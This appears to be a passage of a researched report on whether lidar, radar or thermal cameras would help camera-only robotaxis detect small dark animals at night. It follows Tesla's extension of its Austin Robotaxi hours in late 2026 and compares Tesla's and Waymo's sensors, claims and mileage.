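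In practice, the number of lidar points an object returns also depends on its shape. In *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a test of roadside lidars, a bicycle 20 metres away returned about as many points as a car 40 metres away.

Dark fur reflects less of a lidar's laser light than pale fur, but this should rarely matter at city distances. The echo weakens with the square of the distance, so a black cat that reflects 10% of the light at 35 metres returns about as much as a white wall that reflects 80% at 100 metres. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) cites field tests at a junction in Colorado Springs in which two lidars had ranges of about 100 and 120 metres.

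The road around the animal is a bigger problem, because it also returns echoes, which software has to separate from the animal's. If the lidar sits two metres above the road, a pulse that hits the top of a 15 cm animal at 35 metres would otherwise have reached the road nearly three metres further on. That gap is much larger than a lidar's usual error of a few centimetres, but it shrinks to nothing lower down the body, so a few of the dozen points will look like road.

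Lidar has more trouble mapping the road at long range. *GHySSeg* (2026), which presents a method for finding the road surface in lidar data, reports that beyond about 60 metres the scan lines land around 10 metres apart, so the method can't distinguish a slope from a raised kerb. Closer in, it traced the edge of the road with almost no false positives, even where only a low kerb marked it. Lidar therefore seems able to detect a 15 cm step, about the height of a kitten, at the distances that matter in a city. A kitten may still be harder to detect, because a kerb is much longer and returns far more points.

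Adding lidar to a car would not be enough without software that can interpret a dozen points close to the ground. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) tested programs that had to flag unusual objects using lidar alone. One method scored 2.25 out of 100 for objects within 10 metres and 0.01 for objects 40 to 50 metres away, and results were worse for small objects. A common program for removing the road surface from the data often removed objects as well. The low scores don't mean that lidar would miss most cats, because flagging anything unfamiliar is harder than finding a kind of object that the software has trained on.

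Lidar's advantage over a camera is greatest outside the headlight beams. Its lasers light the sidewalk as well as the road, so it can detect a cat at the curb before the cat steps out.

### Why radar helps less

Radar also works in the dark, but a small animal returns a weak echo. In the Colorado Springs tests, a radar detected vehicles 400 metres away, well beyond its specified 275, but misclassified pedestrians and other vulnerable road users because they reflect radar weakly, and a kitten would reflect even less.

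The main obstacle for radar may be separating the kitten's echo from the road's, rather than the weakness of the echo. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so if a kitten reflected a thousandth as much as a car, a radar that detects cars at 400 metres could in principle detect the kitten at about 70. But a radar beam one degree wide covers about 60 cm at 35 metres, so the echoes from the kitten and the road arrive mixed together. Radar can separate them by speed if the kitten is running towards or away from the car. A crouching kitten, however, approaches the car at the same speed as the tarmac beneath it, and one crossing at a right angle does so at nearly the same speed.

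Radar helps detect larger objects at night. *RICCARDO* (2025) added radar to a single-camera detector, and night detection improved significantly across seven object categories, none of which were animals.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera forms an image from the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, so it needs no light. It can distinguish a grey kitten from grey tarmac if the kitten's coat is warmer than the road. After a hot day, the two can be close in temperature, because tarmac stays warm for hours and fur keeps heat in.

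Resolution also limits thermal cameras. The one in *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling* has 640 pixels across a 75-degree view. A kitten 15 cm tall would appear about two pixels tall at 35 metres and four at 17. A lens with a narrower view would enlarge the kitten, but the car would need more cameras to cover the same area.

Ordinary glass blocks the infrared that thermal cameras detect, so a thermal camera can't sit behind the windscreen, where the wipers would keep its view clear. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling*, a paper by Finnish researchers, describes cameras mounted on the roof. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles* (Puppala, Sarasua and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera fixed to a windscreen wiper. A robotaxi would need a sturdier mounting and some way to clean the lens.

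#### Night tests by sensor

Puppala and colleagues trained their system on 12,037 thermal images of deer in North Carolina, then tested it from a car at twilight and at night. Momoh and Ahmed, who studied cats and dogs, had only 60 real thermal images and made more by altering copies. The Finnish researchers tested ordinary cameras on 1,173 labelled pedestrians in low light, first with standard software and then with the same software trained on labels copied from thermal images.

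| Test | Target | Sensor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppala and colleagues | Deer within 40 feet, clear weather | Thermal camera | Over 95% accuracy |
| Puppala and colleagues | Deer at 80 to 100 feet | Thermal camera | 65% to 75% accuracy |
| Puppala and colleagues | Deer at night | Ordinary camera | Under 60% accuracy |
| *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling* | Pedestrians in low light | Ordinary camera, standard software | 15% found |
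| *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling* | Pedestrians in low light | Ordinary camera, software trained on thermal labels | 21% found |

In *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions*, Momoh and Ahmed (2026) report that their best detector scored 0.988 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed animals and false alarms. The study had 60 original photographs spread over six species, so the score is weak evidence of how well the detector would find a cat on an Austin street.

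The deer results are more useful, but a deer is far larger than a kitten, and the system's range was only about 100 feet (30 metres), less than the stopping distance at 45 mph. The camera was a cheap one with 256 by 192 pixels, so a better one should reach further. Accuracy fell to between 75% and 80% above 90°F, and Austin is often still that hot on summer evenings. Sun-warmed rocks also caused false alarms. Puppala and colleagues don't break down the ordinary cameras' results by distance, so the size of the gap between the two sensors is uncertain.

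The pedestrian figures are less alarming for a camera-only car than they look, because many of the people in those images were far away and a moving car gets more chances to detect them as it approaches. The software was also much smaller than Tesla's. Training it on thermal labels modestly improved detection with the plain camera, but it still missed almost four in five pedestrians.

### Waymo's sensors and its argument for them

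Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views reaching up to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024). The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Electrek. Each new camera has 17 megapixels, about three times as many as Tesla's AI4 front camera. Waymo (2026) announced driverless operation with the new system in February 2026 and described short-range lidars that are accurate to within centimetres close to the car. These matter most for an animal near the bumper, which may be out of a roof lidar's view.

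Waymo also stores detailed maps of the streets it serves. Its blog posts describe the map as one more input, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it especially helpful in poor visibility. If the map includes road height, software can compare that height with the lidar's measurements to look for new bumps.

Waymo, whose cars have lidar, operates around the clock, including the hours when Tesla's Austin service was closed in October. This doesn't prove that lidar made the difference, because Waymo also has its maps and many more miles of experience. Waymo also kept its night service going after its cars hit animals in the dark, so it may accept a risk that Tesla does not.

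Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued against relying on cameras alone in a talk in August 2026. He accepted that people drive with only their eyes and called this a "proof of existence", according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. He considered cameras a reasonable choice for a car that only had to match or assist a human driver. But for a car that has to be much safer than a human, he said, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early" (quoted in Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand* (2026)), so more data and training would bring less and less improvement.

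Dolgov described reliability as a ladder of nines, from 99% to 99.9% and up, with each step taking roughly ten times as much work as the last. Extra sensors can reduce that work. If a camera and a lidar each miss one animal in 100, and their failures are unrelated, both miss the same animal only once in 10,000. But if half of the camera's misses are animals hidden behind parked cars, the lidar misses those too, and the combined system still misses about one animal in 200.

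The ladder therefore supports Waymo best on the problem Musk described, where an animal is in plain view and hidden only by its colour. A camera's failure in that case has little to do with whether lidar would fail. Dolgov gave a similar example from a dust storm in Phoenix, where lidar detected a pedestrian that the cameras could barely see.

Waymo claims that its 200 million miles make it "clear" that cameras are not enough. Those miles are good evidence that its combination of sensors works, but Waymo has not run a camera-only system for comparison, so they can't show where one would stop improving. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

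### Tesla's case against extra sensors

In July 2016 Musk praised radar because, unlike lidar, it "can see through rain, snow, fog and dust", as quoted in Teslarati's *Elon Musk won't be using LIDAR in upcoming Tesla Autopilot update*. At an investor event in April 2019 he called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that "anyone relying on lidar is doomed". Tesla began building North American cars without radar in May 2021 and dropped it from the Model S and Model X in February 2022, according to Teslarati. When asked about the dark in October 2026, Musk cited photon counting.

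Miller reports that Tesla put a new high-resolution radar into its Hardware 4 system in late 2023, but says the Cybercab has neither lidar nor radar.

#### People drive by sight

Karpathy argued in 2019 that cameras can capture the information a driver needs, because roads, signs and traffic lights are designed for human vision. He said a car has to interpret camera images well anyway, because lidar can't detect the color of a traffic light, and that lidar adds little once the car can interpret images well. He called lidar "a crutch" that gives a false sense of progress. Musk said in 2021 that a Tesla should become much safer than the average driver, because it has eight cameras facing in all directions and processes their images faster than any human.

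Some evidence supports this view. In July 2025 the Chinese car platform Dongchedi released a test of driver-assistance systems in 36 cars, run on real roads among other vehicles. Electrek (2025) described it as the largest such test yet. Teslas passed five of the six highway scenarios, while 15 models passed none, according to Bridging News. A Tesla Model X was the only car to avoid a wild pig, although most of its rivals had lidar. NHTSA, the US regulator, has since announced that a 2026 Model Y was the first vehicle to pass its new driver-assistance tests (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*).

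The Chinese test shows that good software with cameras can beat poor software with lidar. It can't show whether lidar would improve Tesla's software, because no car ran the same software with and without the sensor. The test also used a wild pig, which is many times the size of a kitten, so the result may not apply to animals that small. In a night-time construction scene, 47% of cars across all models avoided danger, but that figure combines camera-only cars with the others.

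If Tesla is closing its service at night because it wants its cars to hit fewer pets than human drivers do, the fact that people can drive by sight doesn't show that cameras are enough.

#### Sensors that disagree

Musk's most technical objection is that lidar and radar make a car less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Elon Musk argues lidar and radar make self driving cars more dangerous*. He added that Tesla had turned off its cars' radars to increase safety.

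This was a reasonable complaint about Tesla's old radar. Miller explains that the radar fed the driving system separately and could override it. If a coarse radar then registers a bridge as a stopped lorry, the car brakes for no reason, even when the camera has a clear view. Removing such a radar may well make the car safer.

A modern system can weigh each sensor's evidence by how reliable that sensor is in the conditions, instead of choosing one sensor over another. Electrek argued that every source of information has noise, but redundancy reduces uncertainty. The signal-to-noise ratios from the previous section show by how much. Suppose the camera's ratio for a kitten is 1.9 and the lidar's is 3. If their noise is unrelated, combining them optimally gives a ratio of √(1.9² + 3²), or about 3.6. With the alarm threshold at three times the noise, the camera alone would detect the kitten in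 about 14% of frames and the two together in about 71%, with no more false alarms than before.

Those gains depend on the software weighting each sensor according to its reliability. If it gives a faulty lidar too much weight, Musk's objection applies again. Even then, a disagreement between sensors is useful, because the car can respond by slowing down while it collects more data.

Musk also claimed that disagreement between sensors is "why Waymos can't drive on highways". By February 2026, Waymo was describing an expanding network of freeways. Tesla's driverless cars in Austin were still avoiding highways that summer.

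#### Rain and snow

Raindrops and snowflakes scatter lidar's laser light, which weakens the echo from anything behind them and adds false echoes. Musk preferred radar in 2016 for this reason. Rain and snow also blur a camera's view or cover its lens, but they have little effect on radar, so bad weather is a better argument for putting radar back than for relying on cameras. Waymo says it has redesigned its lidar to cope better with heavy road spray.

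The argument about laser scattering has little bearing on detecting kittens, because grey fur is just as hard for a camera to detect on a dry, clear night, when nothing scatters the lidar's laser.

#### Cost and simplicity

Musk told the 2019 audience that lidars were "expensive sensors that are unnecessary". He has also said that "the best part is no part", since an absent part costs nothing and can't fail. According to Miller, a Waymo might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers in 2019, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* also identified cost as Musk's main complaint about lidar.

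Lidar has become much cheaper since then.

| Source of the figure | Lidar price |
|---|---|
| Early Velodyne unit, 2007 (Miller) | Over $75,000 |
| Velodyne automotive units at production volumes, 2020 (Miller) | About $500 |
| Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on solid-state lidar (Teslarati) | $500 |
| Rivian, per vehicle, 2026 (Potter) | "A few hundred dollars" |

These prices are for single sensors, some of them less capable than the ones Waymo builds for itself. Miller quotes industry projections that a full set with several lidars will cost $2,000 to $3,000 per car by 2030. For a taxi that drives 200,000 miles, $3,000 is 1.5 cents a mile, which is unlikely to decide whether the service makes money.

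The cost argument is stronger for the cars Tesla sells to the public. Adding a $500 sensor to a million cars a year would cost $500 million a year, before installation and repairs. Tesla could fit lidar to Robotaxis alone, but it trains its software on data from customers' cars, which don't have lidar. It would then need to collect lidar data with a much smaller fleet and maintain a second version of its driving system. That extra work is probably Tesla's best remaining reason to stay with cameras, though it has more to do with how Tesla organises its development than with how well lidar works.

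### Whether lidar "is the answer"

In a headline, Lambert called lidar "the answer" to Musk's problem, which is largely right if the problem is detecting a grey kitten in open view on a dark road. Lidar would help most at 45 mph and beyond the reach of the headlights, where a camera may get too little light. At 30 mph, with the kitten in the beam, a camera can in principle detect it in time, so lidar would mainly add a second way to detect it when the software misses it.

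After detecting an animal, a car still needs room to stop or swerve. Suppose that on a dark street a camera takes 0.2 seconds longer than lidar to detect an animal. At 30 mph, this lengthens the car's stopping distance from about 17 metres to 19.5. With lidar, the car could then stop for an animal that ran out 18 metres ahead, but neither sensor would let it stop in time for one 10 metres ahead. The car could still swerve if the next lane was empty, and earlier detection would give it slightly more time to do so.

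If an animal is under the car, as KitKat was, the car has to remember where the animal went or have a sensor that covers the space underneath. More range or better night vision would not help.

The three Waymo collisions described earlier all involved cars with lidar, and the animal's colour wasn't the likely cause of any of them. One would expect this pattern if lidar had largely eliminated the failures that worry Musk and left the ones it can't fix. But three cases are too few to establish that, and collisions with animals the car never detected are the least likely to be reported.

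Tesla's camera-only Model Ys began running around the clock in Dallas in November, so the company does not necessarily need lidar to extend its hours.

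## Later closing times after 11 p.m., October to December 2026

Tesla extended its Austin hours twice more in October 2026, to midnight by mid-month and to 1 a.m. on 22 October. It gave no technical reason for either change. Tesla's Model Ys in Dallas began running 24 hours a day on 11 November, but the latest known closing time in Austin is still 1 a.m.

### Midnight, then 1 a.m.

Tesla extended the Model Y's hours first, and by mid-October riders could book one until midnight, while Cybercabs still stopped at 11 p.m. *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (Rockweew, 2026), an article on a Brazilian technology site, reports that Tesla extended Cybercab hours to midnight on Saturday 17 October. The ID of the X post embedded in the article corresponds to a posting time of 10:22 p.m. on Friday in Austin, when it was already Saturday in Brazil.

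The evidence for the 1 a.m. closing time is a screenshot of the app that a rider, David Moss, posted on X. *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1* (Rockweew, 2026) dates the screenshot to Tuesday 22 October, but the 22nd was a Thursday. The post's ID number corresponds to a posting time of 12:38 a.m. on Friday in Austin, so Moss was apparently using the app more than half an hour after the previous closing time.

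In the table, the dark part of the service day begins at the end of civil twilight, and Tesla's 6 a.m. opening is assumed to be unchanged.

| Date | Closing time in Austin | Cars | Darkness in the service day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2 October | 10 p.m. | Both models | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 2 October | 11 p.m. | Both models | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| 16 October | Midnight | Cybercab (Model Y slightly earlier) | 5 hours 45 minutes |
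| 22 October | 1 a.m., with a distance limit | Not specified | 6 hours 55 minutes |

The daily hours of service in the dark doubled in three weeks, mostly because of the later closing times and partly because the days were getting shorter. If Tesla has kept the 1 a.m. closing time, there will be nearly eight hours of dark service a day by early December.

A yellow banner in Moss's screenshot announced last call at 1 a.m. and limited rides to nearby destinations. Rockweew took this to mean that riders could make only short trips in the final hour. Such a limit would get the cars off the road sooner after closing. At an average of 22 mph, an 11-mile trip that started at 12:55 would end at 1:25. Tesla may have wanted less driving in the small hours, or just to have the cars finish near their chargers.

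Tesla also expanded the service area to include the Circuit of the Americas, a racetrack southeast of the city centre, in time for the Formula 1 race on 25 October. When Moss searched for the track, the app showed a theme park and a karting centre there, each about 11 miles away, but marked both as blocked. It was unclear whether this was due to the late-night distance limit or a restriction at the track.

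Rockweew also wrote, incorrectly, that the hours had kept growing since June. Tesla had withdrawn a 2 a.m. closing time in August, and the new one was still an hour earlier, though many of the late rides before that cut had an employee in the car.

### The October earnings call

On Tesla's 21 October earnings call, Elluswamy said the service would extend to 2 a.m. very soon and that Tesla planned to run it 24 hours a day by the end of 2026, according to Rockweew. Rockweew's report is a second-hand summary in Portuguese, so Elluswamy's exact wording may have been more guarded. In early September he had expected round-the-clock service in the next month or so, two to three months earlier than the new target.

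In *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a report for the Chinese company Tencent, 苏 (2026) wrote that Tesla's Elluswamy also said the Cybercab and the Model Y ran the same software, which Tesla would soon release to customers as v15. He expected the first customer-owned cars to join the Robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027, once Tesla had connected them to its fleet management system and applied its limits on where the cars may drive.

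By the end of September the Robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres (2 million miles) without a driver, about twice the total Tesla reported early that month. Musk said the Austin Cybercab fleet had grown tenfold since its launch. A few days before the call, Rockweew estimated the fleet at about 300 cars, up from 200, based on enthusiasts' drone images. These images can show how many cars are parked at a site, but not how many carry passengers on a given night.

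### Musk's claim to have beaten Waymo in Austin

In late October, an X user named Jason Scharf posted a chart of driverless miles in Austin and wrote that the battle for the city "might already be over". Musk replied, "It was never a real contest."

The chart came from Robotaxi Tracker, which takes its mileage from the companies' own reports. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, found that the two companies' figures covered different periods. Tesla's figure was for its best week so far, which ended on 18 October. Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so its figure was an average for April to June.

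| Driverless miles per week | Tesla, week to 18 October | Waymo, average for April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 438,000 | 406,000 |
| All US cities | 558,000 | 3,900,000 |

Tesla's Austin figure was 8% higher than Waymo's. If Waymo's Austin mileage had grown by more than 8% since the spring, Waymo was still ahead in October. Even if Tesla had passed Waymo in Austin, that was a much smaller achievement than Musk implied in his reply, because Waymo drove seven times as far nationally. Lambert noted that Waymo drove more per week in each of three areas (Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area) than Tesla did in all its cities combined. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel since 2020.

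The comparison doesn't show which company drives more at night. Waymo operates all night in Austin, and Tesla was closed for at least six hours a night, so Waymo may well have driven more miles in the dark even in a week when Tesla drove more in total.

Tesla's Austin mileage rose 30% that week. Later closing times can explain only a small part of the increase, because an extra hour adds about 6% to a 17-hour day and the Cybercabs got the extra hour only on the Friday evening. Most of the increase must have come from adding cars or using them more heavily.

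### What changed between 2 and 22 October

When Tesla moved closing time to 11 p.m., Musk said the company was still trying to avoid pets that are hard to see at night. Less than three weeks later, the cars were running until 1 a.m. Tesla did not say it had solved the problem, and it published no test results on detecting animals.

Better software may explain the later closing times. In September, Elluswamy had tied all-night service to a part of v15, and by 21 October he was describing the fleet's software as the version that customers would soon receive as v15. Tesla may have merged the missing part between those dates. But if a release had clearly solved the problem, Tesla could have gone straight back to 2 a.m. Instead, it added one hour at a time. The Cybercab's later start also suggests a reason other than software, since the Model Y was running the same software and had already moved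 to midnight. Tesla may have wanted more experience with the Cybercab, which had carried the public for only six weeks.

A test result is harder to rule out, because Tesla could have kept it private. But Tesla could not have learned enough from two weeks of the Austin fleet's driving. If the cars drove at an even rate throughout the service day, about 28% of their 438,000 weekly miles, or roughly 120,000, were in the dark. At the rate assumed earlier for illustration, one hard-to-see animal every 20,000 dark miles, the fleet would have met about six a week. Even if it had avoided all 12 in two weeks, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 22%.

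The 120,000 miles also cast doubt on the idea that Tesla was using its closing time to limit night driving. In August it had moved closing time earlier as it added driverless cars, but in October it moved closing time later while its mileage was growing quickly, so its night miles must have risen steeply. Tesla had either come to believe that each night mile was safer than before, decided to accept more risk, or never managed night miles in this way.

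Demand probably influenced the dates. Tesla extended the Cybercab's hours on a Friday evening with a notice about nights out, and riders got the 1 a.m. closing time on the Thursday before the Formula 1 race. A race weekend fills the city's bars and restaurants, although spectators did not need a late car home from the track because the race began at 3 p.m. Demand doesn't explain why Tesla thought the cars were ready to run later.

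The most likely explanation is that Tesla gradually accepted more night driving, perhaps helped by small software improvements, and chose dates when people would want rides. Tesla's internal release dates for the fleet's software would help test this. If each extension came a few days after a new version, software probably mattered more than the one-hour steps suggest.

### The release of v15

*Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first customers received v15 on 21 November and that Tesla planned a wider release in December. These customers still have to supervise the car. On 29 November, *FSD 15 ist da* (Schock, 2026) reported that Musk said the Robotaxis were running the same version.

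The most relevant change for night driving is a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into information the rest of the system can use. Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos and uses it in customers' cars, the Robotaxis and its Optimus robot. Internet videos could help with objects that rarely appear on the road, such as cats, but few show them from a moving car on an unlit road.

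Tesla says v15 is better at spotting small animals, along with potholes, signs and debris, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. This is the closest the company has come to reporting progress on the problem Musk described. The claim, as reported, includes no detection rate or reference to darkness, so the improvement could be large by day and small at night.

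Tesla's main safety claim is that the new encoder improves the critical intervention rate 25-fold. This rate measures how often a human driver has to step in to prevent something serious. Nedelea pointed out that Tesla has not published the earlier rate or the driving conditions behind it. According to Faisal, Electrek estimated that v15 would drive about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 miles for the earlier version.

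If the estimate is right and also holds for the Robotaxis, a fleet driving 558,000 miles a week would get into about 11 such situations in that time, with nobody in the car to step in. Most might end harmlessly, because a careful driver often takes over before a crash is certain. The Robotaxis' rate could also be lower because they drive in areas that Tesla has chosen. But the intervention rate may leave out cases such as a kitten on a dark road, because a driver can't intervene if they don't see the animal either.

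Nedelea describes a drive of about 25 minutes in which the YouTuber Sawyer Merritt found v15 more cautious around pedestrians than v14. In a parking lot, the car braked for someone running across its path before Merritt noticed them. This is encouraging, but it's a single short drive, and a person is much easier to detect than a kitten.

### Hours, fleet and miles in early December

Tesla opened its San Antonio service on 9 November, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026).

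| City | Latest hours reported | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 6 a.m. to 1 a.m. | 22 October |
| Dallas | 24 hours (Model Y) | 11 November |
| Houston, Miami, Orlando, Tampa | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | Early September |
| San Antonio | Not reported | |

The September hours come from IT之家, and some of the entries are probably out of date. Tesla cut the Austin hours in August without a formal statement, so it could also have lengthened them without one. Service in Austin may therefore have run until 2 a.m. or later by December. Elluswamy's deadline for 24-hour service was still a few weeks away.

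It seems odd that Tesla would open all night in Dallas before Austin, where it has much more experience. One possible reason is that the Dallas fleet is smaller. In mid-October, all of Tesla's cities outside Austin together accounted for only 120,000 of its 558,000 weekly miles, so opening all night in Dallas would have added far fewer night miles than in Austin. Tesla could then learn what goes wrong overnight with less risk.

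The whole fleet grew from 420 registered cars in Texas in early September to 1,507 by mid-November. Tesla's total of 10 million autonomous miles, reported in December, is plausible even if it includes no supervised driving. An analyst on the October call suggested that driverless mileage was growing by about 15% a week. If it kept growing at that rate from 558,000 miles a week in mid-October, the total would have risen from 2 million at the end of September to 10 million in the first week of December.

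Crash data for the new hours will arrive late, because Tesla has until 15 December to report a minor November collision to NHTSA.
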